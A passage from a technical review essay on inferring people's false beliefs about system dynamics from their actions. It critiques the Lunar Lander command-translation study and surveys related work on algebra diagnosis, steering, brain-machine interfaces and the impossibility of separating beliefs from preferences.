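The principle could also apply to controls. A system could let a driver overshoot and learn from it in an empty car park, but adjust the driver's input near a wall so that the car moves as they intended. Zhang and colleagues don't test this. Their robot fetches the object rather than explaining the mistake, so the person's understanding of other objects may not change.

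### Translating or teaching

For a single use, translating the person's commands works better than correcting their beliefs if the system already has a good estimate of those beliefs. Someone who borrows a vehicle for five minutes gains little from learning how its lever works, and exaggerated lessons would take up much of that time. However, the system can't estimate a stranger's beliefs without first watching them do known tasks, and they may learn the controls during those tasks anyway.

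Teaching becomes more attractive when the person will use the system for months, because the early mistakes are a small part of that use. Someone who has learned how the system responds can also operate other machines of the same type, or take over when the assistance fails. In flying, surgery and rehabilitation, gaining that skill may be the purpose of practice. A system that translates the person's commands instead would have to keep estimating their beliefs as they changed.

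A system could combine the two by withdrawing its help gradually. It would start by making the lever behave as the driver expects, then make it 10% stronger each time the driver adjusted. After seven or eight steps, the driver would be using the real lever without ever having missed by much more than 10%. This would work badly for someone who ignores small discrepancies, like the simulated arm operator, because they wouldn't notice anything until several steps had added up.

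Teaching does little to help a person who knows the right command but can't give it. Suppose a driver with a stiff hand can't push the lever by less than 0.5, so the smallest speed increase they can make is 1.0. Teaching them about the lever wouldn't give them finer control, but the system could do so by halving every push, without knowing anything about their beliefs.

The same goes for a player who understands Lunar Lander but reacts too slowly. Reddy and colleagues mention physical reaction time as one reason people need help with control. Even if their method mistakes slow reactions for a false belief about the game's speed, a translation that slows the game's response could still help this player. A teaching robot that made the same mistake would keep telling the player something they already know.

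## Do people's errors come from wrong beliefs?

Players can make the same mistakes because they react too slowly or because they misjudge a game's speed, but only misjudging the speed is a false belief about the game. Reddy and colleagues assume that false beliefs about the dynamics are the main cause of bad commands. They tested this on human players in Lunar Lander, a fast game in which slow reactions could also cause many errors.

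### Twelve people play Lunar Lander

The player has to land a spacecraft between two flags without crashing, flying out of bounds or running out of time. The landing site can be in nine places, so there were nine known tasks. The reward function includes a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds, and penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site.

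Nine men and three women took part, with an average age of 24. They learned the rules, practised for 9 to 18 episodes, then played 45 episodes with command translation and 45 without it. Some had translation first and others second, so that improvement through practice would not favour either condition.

The system had no recordings of unassisted play from which to estimate the beliefs of players who started with translation, so the researchers pooled the unassisted recordings of everyone who had already taken part. For example, the system translated the fourth player's commands using beliefs estimated from the first three players. After each player finished, the researchers estimated beliefs from that player's own recordings and checked that the result was the same.

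The program first chose among 100 random combinations of the game's seven physics settings. Game speed affected the quality of the estimate far more than the other six, so the researchers then tried a range of game speeds and kept the other settings at their defaults. Game speed determines how much time passes in the game's physics at each step, so in a slower game the lander moves less between actions, and gravity and the engines change its velocity less. The players' actions fitted a slower game than the one they were playing. The researchers had also noticed that players seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

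With translation, players succeeded more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), with p < 0.0001 for both. Reddy's team show the actual rates only in plots, but the F values indicate how consistent the benefit was. With 12 players and two conditions, the square root of F/12 is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements. This is about 3.0 for successes and 3.2 for crashes, so nearly every player must have benefited.

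Players also felt that the game followed their intentions better with translation. On the 7-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not a significant change. Taken literally, this second statement became less true with translation, which could replace any action the player chose. Without help, the game executed every one. Players apparently judged both statements partly by how well the flight went. They also agreed more that they had landed between the flags (4.00 against 1.92), and landing more often may have made them feel that their intentions were carried out, regardless of why they landed.

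### How translation could help without the right belief

Nobody can directly observe a player's real beliefs, so Reddy and colleagues take the success of the assistance as a sign that their estimate was accurate. But the assistance also made the lander easier to fly. Its average speed fell by 30%, and players went from 18 actions per minute to 84.

A single step shows how translation might slow the lander. This example is not in the paper, and its numbers are invented. The lander is falling at 5 metres per step. Gravity adds 1 to this speed if the main engine is off, and the speed drops by 1 if it is on. The player leaves the engine off, and the system infers that they believe the game runs at half its real speed.

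| | Speed after the step | Distance fallen during the step |
|---|---|---|
| What the system thinks the player expects | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| Real result with the engine off | 6 | 6 |
| Real result with the engine on | 4 | 4 |

The system compares each real result with the expected one. If we add equal noise to the predictions, the KL rule amounts to comparing squared distances, which are 10.8 with the engine off and 3.8 with it on. The system therefore fires the engine although the player didn't. With these numbers, it would do so whenever the lander was falling faster than 1.5 metres per step, and would follow the player's choice at lower speeds.

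Translation would then work as an automatic brake during fast falls. This would help a player who thinks the game is slower than it is, but it would also help one who understands the game perfectly and fires the engine too late. The paper gives the KL divergence as the measure but doesn't explain how the researchers calculated it for Lunar Lander's deterministic physics. We therefore can't be sure the real system behaved this way, though a 30% drop in average speed is what we would expect if it did.

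The increase in actions is harder to interpret. Reddy's team attribute it to players being able to switch between engines quickly enough to keep the lander stable. They don't say whether they counted the players' key presses or the commands the system executed. If they counted executed commands, part of the increase may come from the system's own switching.

One reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues asked whether users might know the controls but fail to choose the right action in time. The reviewer was asking about the grid task, where all the users were simulated, but the question applies better to Lunar Lander. Reddy's team give the game's "relatively fast pace" as one reason people crash.

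Timing alone can also affect performance in other control tasks. *Rapid control and feedback rates enhance neuroprosthetic control* studies brain-machine interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into movements of a device such as a cursor. Control improved when the interface applied commands more often, even though feedback came no faster. The researchers suggest that the brain may use an internal model that also works at a high rate. If so, faster control would help people use what they already know about the device, without correcting any false belief.

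### Could the estimate be picking up noise?

The slow-game estimate might also reflect random mistakes. In a slower game, each action changes the lander's state less, so it matters less which action the player chooses. Under the Boltzmann rule, people choose more randomly when the actions have similar values. Reddy's team uses a version of the rule with no separate β to describe how erratic a player is.

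Suppose that in some state of the real game, the better of two actions is worth 2 more than the other. The rule then predicts that the player will choose it 88% of the time. If the game ran at half speed, each action would have about half the effect, so the difference in value would be roughly 1 and the prediction would fall to 73%. A player who knows the real speed but slips often enough to choose correctly only 73% of the time would therefore look like someone who believes the game runs at half speed.

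This is only an approximation, because changing the speed also changes the values of later states. But it suggests a check that needs no new players. The researchers could fit β and game speed together, then see whether a false speed still improves predictions for play not used in the fitting.

Every player's recordings also led to the same estimate. This could be because the players all share one false belief, or because they share a limit on how fast people can react. The search, which varied only game speed, might also have been too coarse to pick up individual differences.

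Reddy and colleagues also suggest that players might know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version that takes less effort. The estimate would then describe how players plan rather than what they believe about the game.

### Three comparisons the study needed

The study compared translation only with no help. Another test could have people play a slower version of the game, or one with extra drag on the lander, without translating their commands. If they land as often as they do with translation, we can explain the improvement without assuming that the estimate of their beliefs was correct.

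Slowing the game further would help separate false beliefs from slow reactions. Suppose players believe the game runs at 70% of its real speed. They expect to have more time than they do, so they brake too late. If the researchers slow the game to 40%, the same players should expect to have less time than they do, and brake too early. Players whose only problem is slow reactions should keep improving. The researchers would need to look at the first few attempts, before players adjust to the new speed.

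Researchers could also give some players translation based on a deliberately wrong estimate of their beliefs, one that slows the lander as much as the original estimate does. For example, the system might assume without evidence that a player misjudges the side thrusters. If the wrong estimate works as well as the original, the benefit comes from the slower flight.

Finally, the researchers could pause the game and ask players where the lander will be one second later if they do nothing. People who underestimate the game's speed should place the lander too close to its current position, however long they have to think. The bucket and drawing experiments on falling balls showed that the way people answer can affect their accuracy, so having players move a landing pad to the right place would be better than having them draw a path.

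| Comparison | If players think the game is slower than it is | If players know the speed but react late |
|---|---|---|
| Run the game more slowly than they are thought to believe | They brake too early | They keep improving |
| Translate using a wrong estimate that slows the lander equally | It helps less than the original estimate | It helps about as much |
| Pause and ask where the lander will be | They place it too close | They are roughly right |

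Another reviewer wanted Reddy's team to add a task such as hovering, mainly to test how well the method infers what people want. Such a task could also test the estimated beliefs, because a player who underestimates gravity should make related mistakes when hovering, while a bad habit specific to landing might not carry over.

### Mistakes made with time to think

A student working without a time limit might write that 3(2 + 5*x*) equals 6 + 5*x*, an error that slow reactions can't explain. The student has multiplied only the first term in the brackets, perhaps because they think that is the rule. *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2014) looks for such misunderstandings in students' step-by-step solutions. Its method works like the goal inference in Baker's model, but it infers the student's understanding of algebra instead of a goal. It also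 lets students transform an equation however they like, without following a set format.

The student model in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, 2016) includes two types of error. One is a false rule, such as the one about brackets or the idea that 1 + 3*x* can become 4*x*. The other is an arithmetic mistake, such as adding 5.9 and 3.2 to get 8.1. The program can therefore attribute an error to carelessness instead of misunderstanding. Reddy's method allows for carelessness only through the fixed amount of noise in the Boltzmann rule.

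For example, suppose students who believe the false rule about brackets follow it 80% of the time, and students who understand brackets make the same mistake 5% of the time (these percentages are invented). One such mistake multiplies the odds that a student believes the rule by 16, and three in a row multiply them by 4,096. A correct answer divides the odds by almost 5. Repeated mistakes of the same type are therefore strong evidence that a student believes a false rule, while a single one could still be a slip.

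Rafferty's team have also studied people's beliefs about what their actions do in games. *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions* (Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, 2012) starts from how teachers infer what a student is thinking from the actions the student takes to reach a goal. The program makes the same kind of inference over a list of possible beliefs. A single move in a game often can't be marked right or wrong, because whether it makes sense depends on what the player plans to do next.

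*Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015) tested the method in two laboratory experiments. In a simple environment, the method recovered people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did. Scoring that accuracy required a standard for what people believed other than the program's own estimate. The Lunar Lander study had no such standard, so the 2015 result is better evidence that a program can identify real people's false beliefs from their actions.

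This doesn't show how accurate the program or the observers would be in a harder task. The method also needs a list of possible beliefs that includes the person's actual belief, or something close to it. The researchers later used the method to give feedback during a task and to model data from an existing educational game.

Personalised feedback can also test the diagnosis. A program could give some students feedback on the misunderstanding it has inferred and others feedback on a different topic of similar difficulty. If the first group improves more, the program probably identified a real misunderstanding. The second group's feedback serves the same purpose as translating a player's commands with a deliberately wrong estimate. A group with no feedback would not be a sufficient comparison, because extra practice or attention can help students even when the diagnosis is wrong.

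### Steering when the inertia changes

Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, tested people on a steering task, which is much closer than algebra to the example of the dot and the arrow keys. Participants sat on a movable platform in front of a screen. A target appeared briefly on a virtual plane, and they used a joystick to travel to where they remembered it.

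The researchers changed the controls gradually from trial to trial. At one extreme, the joystick mostly set the speed, and the participant slowed quickly after releasing it. At the other, it mostly set the acceleration, and the participant kept gliding, as if on ice. A time constant, τ, describes how slowly the speed fades. One second after release, about 19% of the speed remains when τ is 0.6 seconds, and about 72% when τ is 3 seconds. The researchers also adjusted the maximum speed so that trips would take about the same time on average.

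In some trials, people saw the ground move but the platform stayed still. In others, they sat in the dark and felt only the platform's movement. In the rest, they had both cues. They never found out how close they had come to the target.

People braked more when the joystick was sluggish, but not enough to keep them from travelling further than they did with responsive controls. The correlation between τ and the error in distance was 0.36 with vision, 0.37 with both cues and 0.52 in the dark. We would expect this from people who know that they will coast but underestimate how far.

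Stavropoulos and colleagues explain these errors with a model in which each person starts with an expectation about τ and combines it with what they sense during the trial. Both are bell-shaped distributions over the logarithm of τ. If μ is the centre of the expectation, the person's estimate can be written as

$$\log\hat{\tau} = w\log\tau + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}$$

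where λ is the spread of the expectation divided by the spread of the sensory evidence. A large λ means that the person relies more on what they sense. The average λ was 1.02 with vision and 0.30 in the dark, which gives *w* = 0.51 and *w* = 0.08. For example, suppose someone expects τ to be 1.8 seconds when it is really 3. They would estimate about 2.3 seconds with vision, but only 1.9 in the dark.

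The researchers then used each person's recorded joystick movements to calculate the path they would have followed if τ had equalled that person's estimate of it, which is the path the person should believe they took. On these believed paths, τ no longer had a clear effect on where people stopped. In the model, people stopped when they thought they had reached the place they intended, but they were wrong about where they were.

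This agreement is partly built in, because the researchers chose μ and λ to minimize the errors on the believed paths. The comparisons with other models are more informative. A model in which people assumed the same τ on every trial did about as well in the dark but failed when people could see. In another model, people didn't estimate the dynamics and switched from accelerating to braking at a certain distance from the target. That model predicted that τ would affect the results much more than it actually did.

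The team also considered whether people became less certain of their position during longer trips. Earlier work suggests that this would make them stop too early, but people overshot when the controls were sluggish, so this uncertainty can't explain the result.

Stavropoulos's experiment is stronger evidence than Lunar Lander that people steer badly because they misjudge the dynamics. The researchers varied the dynamics and tested several rival explanations. However, they inferred people's beliefs from the same steering those beliefs were supposed to explain, and their analysis doesn't include people's own judgments of how sluggish the joystick was. The changing controls also made it hard to form a correct belief. A practised Lunar Lander player uses the same controls every time and sees every crash, and so has a much better chance to learn.

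### Reading beliefs from brain activity

Researchers can sometimes record commands in far more detail than a joystick provides. In 2013, Matthew Golub, Steven Chase and Byron Yu introduced a method for estimating how a subject believes a system responds, using the subject's brain activity. According to Reddy and colleagues, the method applies to linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards, and it relies on a delay between an event and the subject's perception of it.

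The same team used this approach to study why two rhesus monkeys made mistakes with a brain-machine interface. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, recorded from an average of 26 units in one monkey's motor cortex and 39 in the other's. A unit is a single brain cell or a small group that the electrodes can't separate. The monkeys moved a cursor to one of 16 targets by changing their brain activity, and received water when they succeeded. They succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and their movements took less than a second on average, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path.

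The interface and the monkey's model of it have the same form:

$$\text{real: } x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t + b \qquad\qquad \text{believed: } \tilde{x}_t = \tilde{A}\tilde{x}_{t-1} + \tilde{B} u_t + \tilde{b}$$

*x* is the cursor's position and velocity, and *u* is the recorded brain activity. The researchers chose *A*, *B* and *b*, so they knew the real dynamics exactly. To estimate the dynamics the monkey believed in, they assumed that it predicts the cursor's current position from slightly old visual information and its own recent commands, then aims straight at the target from there.

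The monkeys seem to predict the cursor's current position. Visual information took about 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded activity in one monkey and 133 in the other. Yet their commands pointed closest to the target when the researchers measured them from the cursor's current position. If the monkeys had relied only on what they had seen, the commands would have pointed closest when measured from where the cursor had been that much earlier.

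Golub's team analyzed attempts they had not used to estimate the monkeys' beliefs. Interpreting the neural activity through the estimated beliefs removed about 65% of the error in the cursor's direction (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). Even when the cursor wandered, the activity would usually have moved it straight to the target if the interface had worked as the monkey believed.

A simplified example shows how one fixed false belief can look like random noise. Suppose the activity of two brain cells, *u*₁ and *u*₂, controls the cursor's speed. The real speed is 2*u*₁ + *u*₂, but the monkey believes it is *u*₁ + 2*u*₂. The monkey wants a speed of 9 and believes that several patterns of activity would produce it.

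| Activity of the two cells | Speed the monkey expects | Real speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 and 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 and 2 | 9 | 12 |

Someone who sees only the cursor would conclude that the monkey is right on average but unsteady. With the monkey's brain activity as well, they can explain all three speeds with the same belief. When Golub and colleagues replaced the brain activity with the cursor's velocity, their method no longer explained the errors. A joystick gives only a few numbers at each moment, so consistent mistakes may look like unsteadiness there too.

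To test whether noise alone could explain the result, the team simulated monkeys with correct beliefs and added noise with the same statistics as the real recordings. The simulated activity fitted the real interface better than the estimated beliefs, the opposite of the result in real monkeys. The real monkeys could also produce movements in every direction, so their errors did not come from an inability to aim the cursor.

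People and animals often have trouble controlling the speed of brain-controlled cursors, and the estimated beliefs also accounted for this problem in the monkeys. According to the estimates, the monkeys intended to hold the cursor steadier before each movement, and then move it faster, than they actually did. The fitting procedure made no assumptions about the intended speed, so this result is a partly independent check on the estimates.

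For one of the monkeys, the researchers also changed the interface on 36 days, altering the direction in which some or all of the units pushed the cursor. The monkey's errors jumped and then gradually fell over an average of 365 successful trials. The estimated beliefs moved towards the new interface over the same period, and moved back when the researchers restored the old one. The estimated beliefs changed gradually even though the interface changed suddenly, as we would expect if the monkey was learning.

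The method may not recover beliefs. It finds the rule under which the monkey's activity points most directly at the target. That rule could describe a habit of producing certain patterns for certain directions, with no expectation about what each pattern will do. Golub and colleagues tried versions of the model in which the monkey makes no prediction of the cursor's position, and these reduced the errors by similar amounts. Much of the 65% therefore depends on how the activity corresponds to directions, not on the monkey's predictions.

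Golub's team suggest building an interface that works the way the monkey believes it does. This would be like command translation, except that the interface itself would change. If this improved control more than recalibrating the interface with the same amount of data, it would show that the estimated beliefs are useful in practice. The result would also be easier to interpret than the Lunar Lander study, because the recalibrated interface used for comparison would also make control easier, but without using the monkey's beliefs.

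### Starting from a known belief

An estimate of someone's beliefs is easiest to test when the beliefs are known in advance. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) does this with a simulated animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains any. The animal can open a box, move, or wait. Opening a box or moving brings a penalty, and resting between the boxes brings a small reward.

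The simulated animal was wrong about how quickly food appeared and disappeared. In the first box, the probabilities per step were 0.15 and 0.05, but the animal believed they were 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose it has just emptied the box and ignores the colour. Three steps later, it thinks there is a 44% chance of finding food, although the real chance is 37%. It may therefore open the box too early, which makes sense given what it believes.

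The program used data from 5,000 steps of this behaviour, which included the colours and rewards the animal saw but not its beliefs. It alternated between estimating what the animal believed about the boxes at each moment and adjusting the underlying probabilities and costs to fit the animal's actions. The final estimates were close to the true values, and a new simulated animal that used them behaved much like the original.

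Wu and colleagues designed the method for neuroscience experiments with real animals but tested it only on simulated ones. Their result is evidence that a program can recover false beliefs when those beliefs cause the errors, as in Reddy's simulations. It doesn't show how often false beliefs cause the errors of real animals or people. The steering experiment, which Pitkow also worked on, comes closer to showing that.

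Researchers can influence a person's beliefs, though they can't program them. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* describes a similar approach for inferring aims. The researchers told people which of two objectives to use in a balancing task, then checked whether they could infer the objective from people's behaviour. They applied the method to monkeys, which they couldn't instruct, only after this check.

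The equivalent for beliefs would be to train people on different versions of the same game. One group could practise Lunar Lander at 70% of normal speed, another at 100% and a third at 130%. Everyone would then play at 100%, without knowing whether the speed had changed. Tian's team did something similar on a small scale by having participants use an ordinary robot arm before one that drifted.

If beliefs about speed cause the errors, the first group should brake too late at the start and the third too early. A program that infers people's beliefs should also give the three groups different estimates, in the right order. If slow reactions cause the errors instead, all three groups should brake too late by about the same amount. The groups might differ in how skilled they become during practice, so the direction of their mistakes would be more informative than their success rates.

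The researchers could then translate each player's actions using either their own group's belief or another group's. People who had practised at 130% would expect the lander to move more per step than it does, so translation based on their own group's belief would be meant to make it respond faster. This might improve their landings while making the game faster, which an automatic brake could not do.

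## Can beliefs and aims be told apart from behaviour?

The researchers chose the goal in Lunar Lander, so their program could treat an action that didn't serve that goal as a clue to what the player believed. Outside the laboratory, the person's goal is often unknown, so a program has to infer both the goal and the person's beliefs from the same actions.

Suppose a robot arm has two unlabelled buttons. Button 1 brings a cup and button 2 brings a plate. If a person presses button 1, there are two sensible explanations.

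| What the person wants | What they think button 1 brings | What they press | What the robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup | The cup | Button 1 | The cup |
| The plate | The plate | Button 1 | The plate |

A hundred presses of button 1 would fit both rows as well as one press does, as long as the person's belief stays the same. The robot could bring the cup and see whether the person pushes it away. This would help only if the robot assumes that people push away things they don't want. By then it would also have brought the wrong object to anyone who wanted the plate.

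The same problem arises when people know what a button is for but not how reliable it is. Suppose a button either brings a drink or does nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0. A confident person thinks the button works 90% of the time and values the drink at 2. A keen person thinks it works 60% of the time and values the drink at 3. The value of pressing is the believed chance of success times the reward:

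$$0.9 \times 2 = 1.8 \qquad\qquad 0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$$

Under the Boltzmann rule, both people press the button with probability e^1.8/(e^1.8 + 1), or 0.86, so no amount of data on this choice can distinguish them.

The two people still need different help. Suppose the button actually works half the time, and the robot could instead hand over a snack that either person values at 1.2. Pressing the button is then worth 1.0 to the confident person, who would be better off with the snack, but 1.5 to the keen person, who would be better off pressing the button.

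If the program also has to estimate β, the number that sets how consistent a person is, it must work with a product of three unknown numbers. Someone with a β of 1.5, a believed chance of 0.6 and a reward of 2 would press the button just as often as the other two people.

### Why more data and simpler explanations don't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into a policy (a choice of action for every state). The planner therefore includes the person's beliefs, skill and biases. The machine observes only the policy and has to infer the reward function and planner from it.

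They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the policy. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even if the machine knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

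The possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines whose observed reward may be wrong. Whatever such a machine does, there is a reward function under which its shortfall from the best outcome is at least half the largest possible.

Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Given a planner and a reward function, a program can get the policy in one more step, by applying one to the other. So no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra instructions are enough to turn the policy into one of these absurd pairs:

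- The person wants nothing, and their planner outputs the policy anyway.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do in each state, and their planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what they do, and their planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

For the robot arm, these would mean that the person doesn't care about crockery, that they love pressing button 1 for its own sake, or that they hate pressing it and always do what they hate. All three are about as simple as an explanation can be, so preferring simpler explanations won't rule them out.

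It can't reliably separate a sensible explanation from its opposite either. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, the person wants the opposite but always pursues what they don't want, so the policy stays the same. In a program, this may only require replacing a search for the highest value with a search for the lowest.

These arguments depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol and all others are very long, but they would need to know the correct explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

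"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures, but does not prove, that sensible explanations of behaviour are more complex than absurd ones. Its main argument is that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so the explanation would have to specify whose judgment it follows. Even if the conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite.

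The theorem allows any planner, whereas methods such as inverse soft Q-learning assume that people plan sensibly given their beliefs. This assumption rules out someone who always does what they hate, but the same behaviour can still fit opposite aims. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may trust the odds and want to win money. Or she may take Bob's confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice plans sensibly in both cases.

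People judge every day what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation, and call these normative assumptions. A machine needs such assumptions too, and researchers have tried several.

### Giving the person a known aim

Tasks with a known reward make it possible to infer a person's beliefs from their behaviour. If the drink has a known value of 2 and the person presses the button 86% of the time, they must believe that the button has a 0.9 chance of delivering the drink. The program can then use this belief when the person returns to pursuing their own aims.

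The program doesn't have to know the whole reward. Suppose each successful press also earns a token that everyone values at 1. Pressing is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the confident person and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to the keen one, so they press 94% and 92% of the time. These rates differ, but the program would need several hundred choices from a person to be fairly sure which rate it was seeing.

This approach assumes that people adopt the aim they are given, and that their beliefs don't change when their aims do. The simulated optimist in the study by Ghosal and colleagues would violate the second assumption. The program also needs a correct model of how people plan. If β is unknown, the program can use a known reward to infer only the product of β and the believed chance. Behaviour on a single known task can also be consistent with absurd beliefs. Even the learned planner of Shah and colleagues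 required either known rewards or the assumption that people are nearly optimal.

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues also depends on known aims, because the experimenter sets the agent's goals. It therefore supports learning an agent's beliefs from its behaviour on known tasks, but doesn't show that anyone could recover beliefs and unknown aims together.

A researcher can also hold the beliefs fixed and infer the aim. If Alice sees Bob's cards before she decides, she knows whether he has the tens, so staying in or folding shows which result she wants. For the drink, the researcher could use a button that visibly works every time. A press would then be worth 2 to the confident person and 3 to the keen one. This method works only if people believe what they are shown, and it is harder to apply to a belief about inertia than to one about a card.

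### Watching the person in several environments

Observing people in different environments can help tell their beliefs and aims apart, even if nobody assigns the aims. If someone removes the plate in full view, a person who wanted it should stop pressing button 1, while a person who wanted the cup should continue. This would distinguish the two people in the first table without the observer having to know in advance what either of them thought the button did.

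Not every change is useful. The next table shows two changes to the drink button, assuming that both people notice and understand them.

| Change to the button | Confident person: value and chance of pressing | Keen person: value and chance of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8, 86% | 1.8, 86% |
| It works half as often as before | 0.9, 71% | 0.9, 71% |
| The robot tries a second time if the first attempt fails | 1.98, 88% | 2.52, 93% |

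Halving the chance of success halves both values, so the tie remains. A second attempt helps the keen person more, because they thought the first was more likely to fail.

The calculation for the second attempt assumes people think the two attempts are independent. If they think the button fails because there are no drinks left, they will expect the second attempt to fail too, and both values stay at 1.8. The program therefore needs an accurate model of how a person's beliefs respond to a change, which is a lot to assume about someone who may be wrong about the machine.

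According to Armstrong and Mindermann, earlier work showed that observing a person in a wide enough range of environments can determine their reward function, apart from its scale, if they act optimally in all of them. They point out that this result doesn't hold when the person's way of planning is unknown. A new environment then shows the program more of the person's policy, but the program can still explain that policy by assuming that the person hates everything they do.

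### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Herman and colleagues set out the problem with three unknowns: the reward function, the dynamics the person believes in and the real dynamics. Their method searches for the combination that makes the recorded actions and results most probable. For a recording with states *s*ₜ and actions *a*ₜ, and leaving out the starting state, it maximises

$$\sum_t \Bigl[\log \pi\bigl(a_t|s_t;\, R,\, T^{\text{believed}}\bigr) + \log T^{\text{real}}\bigl(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t\bigr)\Bigr]$$

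The first term measures how well the reward function and beliefs explain the person's choices, and the second measures how well the real dynamics explain what happened next. For each guess, the program solves the soft Bellman equation, calculates how a small change in each unknown number would affect the fit, and adjusts all the numbers accordingly. Herman's team prove that calculating these effects repeatedly converges to a single answer.

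The formula also shows why beliefs and aims are hard to tell apart. The person's beliefs appear only in the first term, together with the reward function. If the program assumes that the person values the drink more and trusts the button less, the first term can stay the same, and the second doesn't change. The program can't infer what the person expected from what the machine did unless some assumption connects the two.

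In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator knew the real dynamics, which is the strongest possible connection between the demonstrator's beliefs and those dynamics. A simulated traveller crossed a grid based on a satellite image. A move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, where it otherwise had a random result. The reward depended on the brightness of each square and on reaching a goal, and favoured roads.

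The traveller had to weigh short cuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes, so the choice of route gave information about how well moves worked in the forest. The program could use that information even for moves it had rarely or never seen. It needed fewer demonstrations than two methods that didn't adjust the dynamics to fit the traveller's choices. Its estimates of the dynamics were also more accurate and predicted behaviour better on a second satellite image.

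This is good evidence that a competent person's choices can help a program learn how the world works. It doesn't test whether the program can infer someone's false beliefs, because the traveller had none and the program was given that fact.

### Assuming that the person is nearly right

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, loosen this connection. They estimate a reward function and believed dynamics together, but start from a prior that favours beliefs under which the recorded results were likely. Their program maximises

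$$\sum_t \Bigl[\log \pi\bigl(a_t|s_t;\, R,\, T^{\text{believed}}\bigr) + \lambda \log T^{\text{believed}}\bigl(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The believed dynamics now appear in both terms. The number λ sets how accurate the program assumes the person's beliefs are. At λ = 0 the results don't affect the inferred beliefs, and a large λ forces the beliefs to match the results.

In the drink example, suppose the program has recorded 20 presses and the button worked 18 times. The confident and keen explanations fit the person's choices equally well, but the results were more likely under a belief of 0.9 than 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the prior therefore makes the confident explanation almost ten times as likely as the keen one, while with λ = 0.001 the two are almost equally likely.

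Wei's team tested three values of λ on a 5-by-5 grid in which an expert travelled from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reward estimate for each square can be read as the probability that it is the goal. The true goal received 0.43 at λ = 0.5, 0.41 at λ = 10 and 0.21 at λ = 0.001. A method that learned the dynamics first and then kept them fixed gave the true goal 0.36.

At λ = 0.001, which Wei and colleagues compare to Herman's method without the assumption of accurate beliefs, the program also inferred diagonal moves that the grid didn't allow, most of them towards the goal. It explained the expert's actions partly by giving them better outcomes than they really had. The prior is meant to limit this trade-off between high rewards and optimistic beliefs, but Wei's team say that it does so only "to some extent".

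Wei and colleagues also tested two versions of the method on simulated robots that run, walk or hop. The two versions outperformed the other methods in six of nine tests and came very close to the best in two more. These tests measured how well the robots moved after learning from an expert, so they support the method as a way of copying skilled behaviour. The researchers leave the choice of a prior for people with biased beliefs to future work.

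That choice would be difficult, because the prior would break the tie only by building in an answer. If the person believes that the button works 60% of the time, the program will reach the wrong conclusion, and more data will only strengthen the error. After 100 presses with the same success rate, the odds in favour of the confident explanation at λ = 0.5 would be about 82,000 to one.

The prior does even worse with the person who forgets inertia and expects the dot at 0.52 when it moves to 0.58. If the program treats this expectation as certain, the recorded result has zero probability under the person's real belief, so any λ above zero rules that belief out. Adding noise to the expectation could avoid this, but the prior would still pull the program's estimate away from the person's real belief.

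The assumption may do little harm when people's beliefs are only slightly wrong. In simulations reported in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), small differences between the assumed and actual policies led to small errors in the inferred rewards.

### Learning the beliefs first

Reddy and colleagues compared these approaches on their 7-by-7 grid, using the simulated user who mixes up the keys the same way on every square. Each program inferred a reward for every square from the user's key presses. The researchers then worked out the best policy for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward it collected.

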